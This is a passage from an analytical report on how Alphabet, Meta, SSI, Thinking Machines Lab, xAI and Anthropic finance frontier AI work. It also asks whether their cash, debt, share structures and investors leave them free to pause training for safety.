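DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had told staff in 2017 of a plan to separate from Google. One idea was a legal structure similar to what nonprofit groups use, because the leaders thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told employees that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

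DeepMind was in a weak position to insist on independence from Google. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Its revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. An independent DeepMind would have needed new backers to cover similar losses every year and to pay for computing. Even with those backers, it could not have left without Google's consent, because Google owned its shares. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet therefore has the final say over any decision to slow Google DeepMind's AI training.

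### How much Alphabet and Meta pay for themselves

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Dividing it by capital spending gives the share of that spending the company could cover from its own business. The figures below include equipment for advertising and cloud customers as well as for AI research. Neither company publishes how much of this spending goes to training frontier models.

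| $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Capital spending, July–September 2026 | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | −9.1 | −2.1 |
| Share of capital spending covered | 82% | 94% |
| Planned capital spending, all of 2026 | 195–205 | 135–145 |

The Alphabet figures are from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), a report on the company's results by Luis Rijo, who runs the trade news site PPC Land. Meta published its own figures in October (Meta, 2026). The quarter they cover was Meta's first with negative free cash flow in over a decade, according to *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (Business Standard, 2026).

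Alphabet looks more dependent on outside money in the third quarter of 2026 than over the first nine months, because unsold inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items tied up $17.4 billion of its cash between July and September. Over the nine months, it generated $127.1 billion in cash, enough to cover 96% of its roughly $132 billion in capital spending. To meet its plan, it has to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter. If its cash flow in that quarter matches the average of the first three, it will cover 83–87% of the year's capital spending. The same calculation gives 89–96% for Meta. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

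Both companies are raising far more than their current shortfalls. Alphabet's shortfall in the third quarter was $9.1 billion, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares. Its total debt had already passed $100 billion by June, when Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026) put its borrowing over the previous year at more than $85 billion. The share sale announced that month grew to almost $85 billion, and *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) called it the largest stock offering ever. Alphabet had set aside about $30 billion of it for taxes on employees' share awards, so not all of it was for AI. Alphabet also plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which is not counted in its capital spending.

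Meta had $80.9 billion of long-term debt at the end of September, slightly less than its $82.5 billion of cash and securities. In late October, Meta (2026) announced a plan to raise about $35 billion from share offerings straight away and perhaps $60 billion later. It increased the first part to $37.5 billion when it set the price. About a third of this is preferred stock, which pays a 6.5% dividend until it converts into ordinary shares in 2029. The other $25 billion comes from forward sales, in which banks sell shares to investors now and Meta can wait until November 2027 to deliver its own shares to the banks and collect the cash (Meta, 2026). This in effect reserves the money at today's share price. Raising $25 billion at $625 a share dilutes existing owners' stakes by only about 1.5%.

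*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) examines a filing in which Meta's directors explained the hurry to raise money. Management had told the board in May that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as autumn 2026. A committee of independent directors accepted that Meta had enough for its current needs, but wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options", and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as competitors. The committee was also defending a new share structure that suited Zuckerberg, so it had reason to make the need sound urgent. Even so, Meta has now raised so much that it competes with the independent laboratories for investors' money.

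Meta and Alphabet have made even larger commitments for future spending. Meta's total about $825 billion, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's at $1.08 trillion, with payments stretching past 2031. Each total equals a little over six years of the company's operating cash flow at the 2026 rate. Both companies can still pay for most of their current construction themselves, but their plans depend on either much higher earnings or continued access to lenders and investors.

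### Why outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders

New shareholders normally gain influence along with their shares. At Meta they gain very little, because Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg held about 341.2 million Class B shares and 1.2 million Class A shares on 1 October 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). That is 13.4% of the company but 60.6% of the votes:

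(10 × 341.2 million + 1.2 million) ÷ 5,632 million total votes = 60.6%.

Meta's shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg together hold 39.4% of the votes, so a shareholder proposal on AI can pass only with his support.

Zuckerberg's holding companies approved Meta's new non-voting Class C shares in writing on 20 October 2026, and Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) told other shareholders that there would be no meeting and that no further approval was necessary. The independent directors had met 33 times over eight months to negotiate the change. They proposed that his ten-vote shares become ordinary ones if he died, left Meta or sold much of his stake. He refused, and also said he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power.

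Zuckerberg's majority was in little danger. If Meta had raised the whole $95 billion by selling one-vote shares at $625, his share of the votes would have fallen from 60.6% to about 59%. Meta would have had to sell roughly $750 billion of them to bring him down to half. He also had a personal reason to want the new Class C shares, since California may introduce a wealth tax that could cost him $12 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, points out that he could pay it by selling those shares and keep the ones that give him control. The main condition on this fundraising came from Zuckerberg, and investors accepted it.

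Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a similar but weaker arrangement. Together they held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes according to its 2025 filings, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could in principle win a vote if the two disagreed. Google introduced non-voting shares in 2014, after settling a lawsuit from shareholders who objected to them. When the investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion of Alphabet stock in June 2026, it paid $351.81 for each voting share and $348.20 for each non-voting one. The 1% difference suggests that investors place little value on votes that cannot change the outcome.

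Shareholders who disagree with the founders can still sell their shares, which lowers the share price. This matters more now that both companies are selling tens of billions of dollars of shares than it did when they paid for everything themselves.

### How markets treated Meta's delays

In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta's shares fell by about 2% that day, which cut its market value by more than $30 billion but did not threaten its ability to pay for AI. A month later Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. An independent developer would probably have had to persuade investors before it could spend that much to recover from a disappointing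 main model.

The second delay affected Muse, an AI assistant that carries out tasks for its users. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had held back the launch over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta released Muse that month. Its popularity helped make September the best month for Meta's shares since 2022, according to a CNBC report cited in Ekonomist's *Gelirleri yüzde 26 arttı, hisseleri coştu* (2026).

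These reactions do not show that investors tolerate delays for safety better than delays for poor performance. Investors learned of the Behemoth delay while the model was still unfinished, but a monthly share price for September mixes any reaction to the Muse delay with enthusiasm for the product. A successful launch may have made the wait unimportant. The safest conclusion is that holding back a product did no visible lasting damage to Meta's access to capital.

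Shareholders appear to worry more about spending. Alphabet's shares fell about 11% in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results in October 2026, several times the fall that followed the Behemoth news. Capital spending was only one cause, since Alphabet had also missed profit forecasts, partly because of losses on its investments in other companies. But if investors dislike heavy spending this much, some might welcome a company's decision to delay its next large training run and buy fewer chips.

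### Whether self-funded developers are freer to slow down

Alphabet and Meta should be able to afford a training pause more easily than any independent laboratory. The hypothetical developer described earlier needed an extra $10.8 billion to get through a six-month pause, and could not afford it. Meta could cover that with about 13% of its cash and securities. In the third quarter of 2026 it took a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, and its shares still rose by about 2.5% after it published the results. It also expects to lose $18–19 billion this year on Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division. Zuckerberg has kept that division going through years of losses, and outside shareholders could not force him to close it.

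If either company paused a training run, it could also put the freed chips to other uses. Meta told investors that it could move its capacity between model training, its core business and new products. Alphabet said in June that it could not supply all the AI computing its customers wanted, and its cloud revenue doubled in the year to September. For several months, a pause might even bring in more money than it cost. Either company would lose more later if a rival's models drew users away from Google Search or Meta's apps.

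Yet by early November 2026 neither company had publicly slowed the training of a frontier model for safety reasons. The Muse delay is the closest case, but Zuckerberg described a delayed launch and did not say that Meta had stopped any training. Meta said in October that it would "continue investing aggressively" in 2027.

The richest developers have not been the first to slow down, which suggests that lack of money is not the main thing stopping developers from doing so. Their behaviour fits better with fear of rivals or a belief that slowing down is unnecessary. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, so his obstacle is competition. Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down. He has not said that he wants to pause, so his freedom to do so remains largely untested.

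Two companies are a small sample, and the absence of reported delays is weak evidence that none occurred. An independent laboratory that postpones a training run may have to explain to investors in its next funding round why it has no new model. Alphabet could postpone a run for several weeks, give the chips to cloud customers, and report nothing unusual in its quarterly results.

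## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI: how much management matters to investors

Alphabet and Meta pay for most of their AI work with profits from their other businesses, but a new laboratory has to persuade investors before it can train anything large. Critics of the AI boom think investors have become too easy to persuade, and that a famous founder can raise billions of dollars however badly the company is run. If the critics are right, investors would be unlikely to punish a laboratory for slowing down, but they would not restrain a reckless one either.

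A "badly run" company may have weak researchers, no plan for earning money, a team that keeps losing its senior people, or a record of broken promises and harmful products. Three laboratories founded since 2023 had different problems of this kind. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had no plan to sell anything, Thinking Machines Lab lost several founders within a year, and xAI lost founders while its chatbot, Grok, caused repeated scandals. All three started with well-known researchers, so their funding doesn't show whether investors would overlook weak research.

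### Safe Superintelligence: money without a product

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Altman. In June he founded SSI with the investor Daniel Gross and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts across nearly all fields. The founders wrote that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that the company's website still promised "one goal and one product" in October 2026.

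| Date | Sum raised | Reported valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and others |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks Capital (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia and others |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $4–5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in the seven months between its first two funding rounds. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal account from early 2025, when the expected valuation was still $30 billion. SSI then had about 20 employees, so that valuation came to roughly $1.5 billion per employee. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods used at OpenAI, but outsiders knew almost nothing about his new approach.

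Estimates of the third investment come from press reports of SSI's total funding. Singh cites *The Economist*'s figure of $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI expected the deal to increase its computing capacity tenfold within a year.

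Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after the startup gave it rare access to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Nvidia relied on that research because SSI had no business to examine. It also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI had been using Google's chips and would now move to Nvidia's. An investor with nothing to sell to SSI might have wanted stronger evidence or a lower price.

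By the time of this deal, SSI had lost one of its three founders. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross, SSI's chief executive. Sutskever took over as chief executive in July and told staff that they had the computing power and the team they needed. Gross's departure did not prevent the much larger investment a year later, perhaps because investors had mainly been backing Sutskever.

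SSI also needed less money than its rivals. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the $3 billion his company had raised went further than it seemed to. Larger laboratories use much of their computing power to serve customers, and they employ many engineers and salespeople for their products. SSI could spend nearly all of its money on research. But it had no revenue, so its runway depended entirely on what it had already raised.

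SSI is the closest example of investors funding a laboratory that declines to compete on products. It is weaker evidence that investors would fund a laboratory that slowed its research, because SSI's founders promised in 2024 to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They were holding back releases but were not slowing training. SSI also had no customers to lose or sales forecasts to miss, unlike an established developer.

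The promise may not last. Globes reported in August 2026 that SSI could soon unveil a product. Nine months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that the plan might change, either because superintelligence took longer than expected or because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use before it was finished. Neither reason was about money, but a tenfold increase in computing will raise SSI's bills, and without sales it can only pay them by returning to investors.

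### Thinking Machines Lab: losing founders while raising money

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation. Five months later it raised $2 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and AMD. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* gives the valuation as $12 billion, while Banker's *Thinking Machines на Мира Мурати сключва десетмилярдна сделка с Nvidia* (2026) gives $10 billion. Both could be right if the lower figure excludes the $2 billion raised.

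Investors learned little about Thinking Machines Lab's plans before they paid. One who met Murati complained to a reporter that she pitched a company with the best AI people but would not answer questions about it. Investors also accepted very little control. According to press reports on the round, Murati's vote on the board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. The founding team held shares with 100 times the normal voting power and had authorised her to vote on their behalf.

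Such shares can keep founders in charge of a company they barely own. If founders hold a fraction *x* of all shares and each of their shares carries *k* votes, they have a majority when

*kx* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/(*k* + 1).

Founders whose shares carry ten votes each, as at Meta, can keep a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the company. With 100 votes a share, they need just under 1%. Murati could therefore raise money many times without losing control to other shareholders, who could not outvote her if she decided to delay a model.

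Murati's control over investors did not stop some of her co-founders from leaving. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph had been chief technology officer, and Murati replaced him with Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch, a widely used set of software tools for building AI models.

Two months later Nvidia made what both companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, whose only product at the time was Tinker, a service for adapting other companies' openly available models. Thinking Machines agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, starting in 2027. Banker puts the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The $2 billion from the first round would have covered at most 4% of the total. Thinking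 Machines can rent the capacity instead of building it, but it can't keep paying for a gigawatt for long without far more revenue or another large round.

That round has been slower to arrive. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Thinking Machines Lab was in early talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, but no such round followed. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, led by the existing investor Accel. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relayed a higher target of $5–6 billion. Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reported that in November the company was still preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, and that a third of the team had left.

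If the round closes on these terms, the company's valuation will have more than tripled since its first round despite the departures. Selling $5 billion of shares at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion would give new investors 11.1% of the company, up from 9.1% at $50 billion, so the lower valuation would be a mild penalty for existing owners. But Nvidia would supply about half the money and earn some of it back through chip sales. Other investors would provide $2.5–3 billion, not much more than the company raised before anyone had left.

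It is hard to know how much the departures contributed to the delay, because the market fall in autumn 2026 also made investors more cautious. The departures may have harmed the company's research more than its fundraising. A laboratory can slow down even as it raises more money if its researchers leave for better pay or more computing power elsewhere.

### xAI: fundraising through scandals and departures

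Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers, several of whom had worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The timeline lists xAI's main funding alongside events that might have put investors off. The sums and valuations come from company announcements and press reports.

| Date | Funding and mergers | Departures and scandals |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion of equity at a $24 billion valuation | |
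| December 2024 | $6 billion of equity at about $45–50 billion | |
| March 2025 | Merger with Musk's social network X, valuing xAI at $80 billion | Two co-founders have left by this point |
| May 2025 | | Grok raises "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers |
| July 2025 | $5 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity | Grok praises Hitler; the chief financial officer leaves |
| August 2025 | | The co-founder Igor Babuschkin leaves |
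| January 2026 | $20 billion of equity at about $230 billion | Grok users create sexualised images of women and children; regulators in several countries investigate |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI with shares, valuing it at $250 billion | Two more co-founders leave, making six of the original twelve |

Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI had not been "built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By the end of that month, according to press reports, he was the only founder still at the company.

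xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, after aiming for $15 billion. But investors had been discussing the round for weeks before the images spread. The round therefore shows that the scandal didn't make them withdraw at the last moment, but not what terms they would have offered if they had known about it from the start. The earlier scandals are a better test of how much conduct matters to investors, who had months to consider them and still invested at nearly three times the March 2025 valuation.

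Lenders were more demanding and charged a high interest rate to compensate for the risk of default. Bloomberg reported that most of the July 2025 debt carried interest of about 12.5%. At that rate, interest on the whole $5 billion would be roughly $600 million a year. Bloomberg also reported that xAI's revenue was $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about $430 million at an annual rate, and that the company had used $7.8 billion of cash in nine months. At that rate of spending, the $20 billion raised in January would have lasted less than two years.

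Some of xAI's money came from other companies that Musk ran. SpaceX reportedly supplied $2 billion of the July 2025 equity. Tesla invested another $2 billion in January 2026, after an advisory vote in which more shareholders supported investing in xAI than opposed it, although many abstained. These companies were poorly placed to judge xAI's management independently. Outside investors put in most of the money, but they knew that Musk could probably find more if xAI ran short.

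### SpaceX's merger and stock market listing

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Investors who had bought into xAI a month earlier at a $230 billion valuation received SpaceX shares in exchange. Like DeepMind after its sale to Google, xAI could now draw on a larger company's resources, but xAI's founder, Musk, also controlled the buyer.

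SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June. It priced its shares at $135, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists computing for AI among the planned uses of the money, alongside rockets and satellites. Channel NewsAsia's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* explains why later reports give a higher figure than $75 billion. SpaceX first sold 555.6 million shares, and three days after the listing it announced that its underwriters had bought another 83.3 million through a greenshoe option. This common arrangement lets the banks running a listing buy up to 15% more shares if demand is strong.

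The extra shares account for almost the whole gap:

555.6 million × $135 = $75.0 billion
638.9 million × $135 = $86.25 billion

The second total is still about $0.55 billion higher than the reported $85.7 billion. Underwriters' fees may explain the difference, but the press reports do not say whether SpaceX had deducted them.

Investors placed orders worth more than $250 billion in SpaceX's IPO, according to Channel NewsAsia. The Tech Portal's *SpaceX's IPO raises record $85.7Bn as underwriters sell 15% additional shares* (2026) reported that individual investors alone bid for more than $70 billion and that the shares gained about 19% on their first day. Musk kept voting control. SpaceX sold only about 5% of the company, whereas xAI had sold almost 9% in January for less than a quarter of the money.

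This demand is poor evidence of what investors thought of xAI. They were also buying the leading rocket launch business and Starlink, a satellite internet service, and SpaceX earned money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic. Some may have bought the shares despite xAI. The research firm CFRA recommended selling because it thought SpaceX's growth plans were extremely ambitious and its need for capital was very high (Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Extends Its Relentless Rally* quotes its reasons). That recommendation was unusual, and SpaceX's shares rose despite CFRA's doubts.

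The merger did free xAI from having to raise money on its own record. Four days after the listing, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, for $60 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Final IPO Tally Shifts Upward to $85.7 Billion* (2026) describes the purchase as a way to help xAI compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The price was about three times what xAI had raised in its largest round. xAI's access to capital therefore came to depend much more on Musk's control of SpaceX than on how well the laboratory was run.

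### Laboratories that could not continue alone

Other AI companies with good researchers did run out of options. Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind and Google, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. Its assistant, Pi, had millions of users but earned little. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Investors reportedly got slightly more than their money back.

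Adept, which built AI agents to operate office software, made a similar deal with Amazon three months later. Two of its founders had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, but both had soon left Adept. The company said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising. Amazon hired the chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team.

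Stability AI's failure was more clearly connected to management. It became famous in 2022 for supporting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and raised about $100 million. Forbes later reported that the company expected to spend $99 million on computing in 2023 against revenue of $11 million. The investment firm Coatue called for the founder, Emad Mostaque, to resign, and blamed him for the company's finances and the loss of senior staff. He left in March 2024. New investors rescued Stability that June, after suppliers agreed to forgive much of what it owed.

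| Company | Reported funding | Lead founder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | $1.5 billion | Mustafa Suleyman, left | Microsoft hired most of the staff |
| Adept | $0.4 billion | David Luan, left | Amazon hired much of the team |
| Stability AI | About $0.1 billion before its rescue | Emad Mostaque, left | Survived on a smaller scale |
| SSI | $7–8 billion | Ilya Sutskever, stayed | Independent |
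| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion plus Nvidia's undisclosed investment | Mira Murati, stayed | Independent and raising money |
| xAI | About $42 billion including debt | Elon Musk, stayed | Part of SpaceX |

Investors seem to tolerate losing nearly everyone except the lead founder. However, founders' departures may partly be a result of funding trouble rather than its cause, since Suleyman and Luan left when they could see how hard the next round would be. Who the founder is also matters. Sutskever turned down Meta's offer for SSI, and Murati's votes would let her refuse an offer that her shareholders wanted to accept. Mostaque also had a majority of votes at Stability, but he had no obvious source of money once his investors had lost confidence.

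xAI raised its first $6 billion in May 2024, between the deals that ended Inflection and Adept as independent developers, so a general shortage of capital does not explain the three failures. Investors were choosing between laboratories, and they gave the largest sum to a founder with a record of building large companies and a fortune of his own. Inflection and Adept also had strong researchers, but they had to pay for the next generation of models with much smaller funds and little revenue. SSI avoided that problem at first by serving no customers.

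These deals may also have made later investors less careful. If a large company will pay for a strong research team even after the laboratory's business has failed, investors can expect to recover some of their money. But shareholders receive nothing if rivals hire the researchers one at a time, as Meta and OpenAI did at Thinking Machines. Investors therefore have a reason to care whether the team stays together, even if they don't expect the company to sell much.

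### Whether investors screen less when money is plentiful

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied whether venture investors chose worse companies or riskier ones during booms. They followed 12,285 US startups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Both worse and riskier companies fail more often, but the riskier ones should also have larger successes.

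| | First funded in busy periods | First funded in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on a stock exchange | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in the first three years, listed companies | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the chance of listing by the average value gives about $38 million per startup funded in busy periods and $26 million in quiet ones. This ignores acquisitions and the larger sums startups raised in busy periods, so it doesn't prove that investors earned more. But it shows why a high failure rate alone is poor evidence of careless screening.

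To allow for other differences between the companies, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimated

*Y*ᵢ = *α* log(*N*ₜ) + *βX*ᵢ + *φ* + *τ* + *ε*ᵢ.

*Y*ᵢ is 1 if startup *i* failed and 0 if it did not. *N*ₜ is the number of other startups that received their first funding in the same quarter. *X*ᵢ covers features such as the startup's age and the size of its first round, *φ* and *τ* adjust for its industry and the period, and *ε*ᵢ is the variation these terms don't explain. The estimate of *α* was 0.137, so 10% more funded startups in a quarter raised the chance of failure by about 1.3 percentage points. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35%. The same move added about $54 million to the value of companies that went public.

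The internet bubble accounts for much of the effect on failure. When the two economists left out startups funded between 1998 and 2000, *α* fell to 0.057. At that rate, the same move from a quiet to a busy quarter would raise the chance of failure by about 6 percentage points instead of 15. The effect on value at listing did not shrink, which supports their view that investors were taking more risk rather than simply choosing badly.

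Busy periods may just be times when riskier ideas are available. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but they raise money from the same pension funds and university endowments as venture capital funds. When these institutions put more into private investments generally, some of the money reaches startups, whether or not startups have better ideas. The results were stronger with this method. They also held when the economists compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet periods, so the arrival of inexperienced investors was not the whole cause. The most experienced investors had the largest successes.

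Abundant money can still weaken investors' control. In their research review, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) wrote that investors competing for popular deals may offer founders better terms and exercise less oversight. Shares with extra votes had become more common, and a founder who holds them is hard to replace. Murati's terms fit this pattern closely. The review also cites an estimate that doubling the money promised to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7–20%, much less than SSI's sixfold increase.

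*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines a different reason for lighter oversight. After Amazon began renting out computing in 2006, internet startups could test their ideas without buying servers. In the sectors that benefited most, first funding rounds shrank by about 20% compared with other sectors, and each investor nearly doubled the number of first investments it made per year. Investors took board seats less often and abandoned more companies early. The startups failed more often, but those that raised a second round gained nearly 20% more value than similar companies in other sectors.

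Their explanation does not easily apply to frontier laboratories. Cheap computing made it sensible to make many small investments and see how they turned out, but a frontier laboratory needs expensive computing before anyone can tell whether its idea works. Ewens and colleagues found that the share of investment going to technologies that were costly to test had fallen. Investors who gave SSI or Thinking Machines billions of dollars were therefore not following the low-oversight strategy the study describes, even if they ended up with just as little control.

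The older evidence has a similar limit. The average startup in the 1985–2004 sample raised $5.5 million in its first round, and Thinking Machines raised more than 360 times as much. Thinking Machines' investors could not spread their money over hundreds of similar companies. Some were also chipmakers that wanted customers, a motive that venture capital studies do not measure.

Janeway and colleagues describe a model in which a sound startup fails to raise money because each investor expects the others to stay out of the next round. The startup needs several rounds before it can support itself, so an early investor could lose everything even if the technology is good. A laboratory that halted training for a long time could have the same problem even if its current investors approved, because they would also have to believe that future investors would approve.

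### The companies that never got funded

Studies of funded companies can't show how many badly managed ones investors turned away. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample contains only companies that an investor had already chosen. Investors also chose SSI, Thinking Machines and xAI, and even Inflection, Adept and Stability. Janeway and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of new US companies receive venture capital, but this is not a rejection rate, because most of the rest never look for it.

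Suppose that 100 well-managed teams and 100 badly managed ones ask for money, and investors fund ten of the first group and two of the second. Someone who looks only at the twelve funded teams will see two badly managed ones and may conclude that management does not matter, even though good management made a team five times as likely to get funding.

Money is also unevenly spread among funded laboratories. Singh, citing *The Economist*, reports that 29 new research laboratories raised $23 billion over two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. If the 29 include SSI and Thinking Machines, those two raised at least $10 billion by the same estimates, and the other 27 raised less than $0.5 billion each on average. That would not pay for one percent of a gigawatt data centre. Nobody publishes a list of the research teams that investors refused, so it is unknown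 how many had a record as good as that of Sutskever or Murati's colleagues but were refused because of a business plan or a quarrel between founders.

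## Anthropic up to its stock market filing: cash, commitments and control

Anthropic has had little trouble finding investors. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, about two-thirds of it in two rounds that year, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic disclosed these figures on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It amended the S-1 on 2 November to add its results for July to September. The filing is far more detailed than anything SSI or Thinking Machines has published, so it allows a fairly direct estimate of how long Anthropic could afford to slow down.

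### Early backers and cloud companies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explained in 2023 that they also believed leading on safety meant building advanced models themselves. So they needed far more money than a research institute would.

Anthropic's first investors shared its founders' concerns about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on existential risk, led the $124 million round in 2021. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round and supplied about $500 million of it. Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay its customers. Anthropic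 had already received the money and the shares had no votes, so it lost neither cash nor control.

Cloud companies invested next. By October 2025, Google had invested roughly $3 billion and Amazon $8 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Both also rent computing to Anthropic, which has since promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, almost $14 for every dollar Amazon had invested by October 2025. In a similar arrangement in November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia offered to invest up to $15 billion and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*.

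Financial investors supplied most of the later money. The table shows the main rounds from 2025 onwards, and the last column gives the sum raised as a share of the post-money valuation.

| Date | Sum raised ($ billion) | Post-money valuation ($ billion) | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 7.9% |
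| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 6.7% |

Anthropic raised almost 19 times as much in May 2026 as in March 2025 for a similar share of the company. Anthropic (2026) announced that Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital had led the May round. Fortune (2026) called demand for the round "relentless".

### The decision to accept Gulf money

Amodei had warned for years about authoritarian governments gaining powerful AI. In 2024, when FTX's administrators were selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. But the largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, a state fund in Abu Dhabi.

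In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial stake and no influence over the company.

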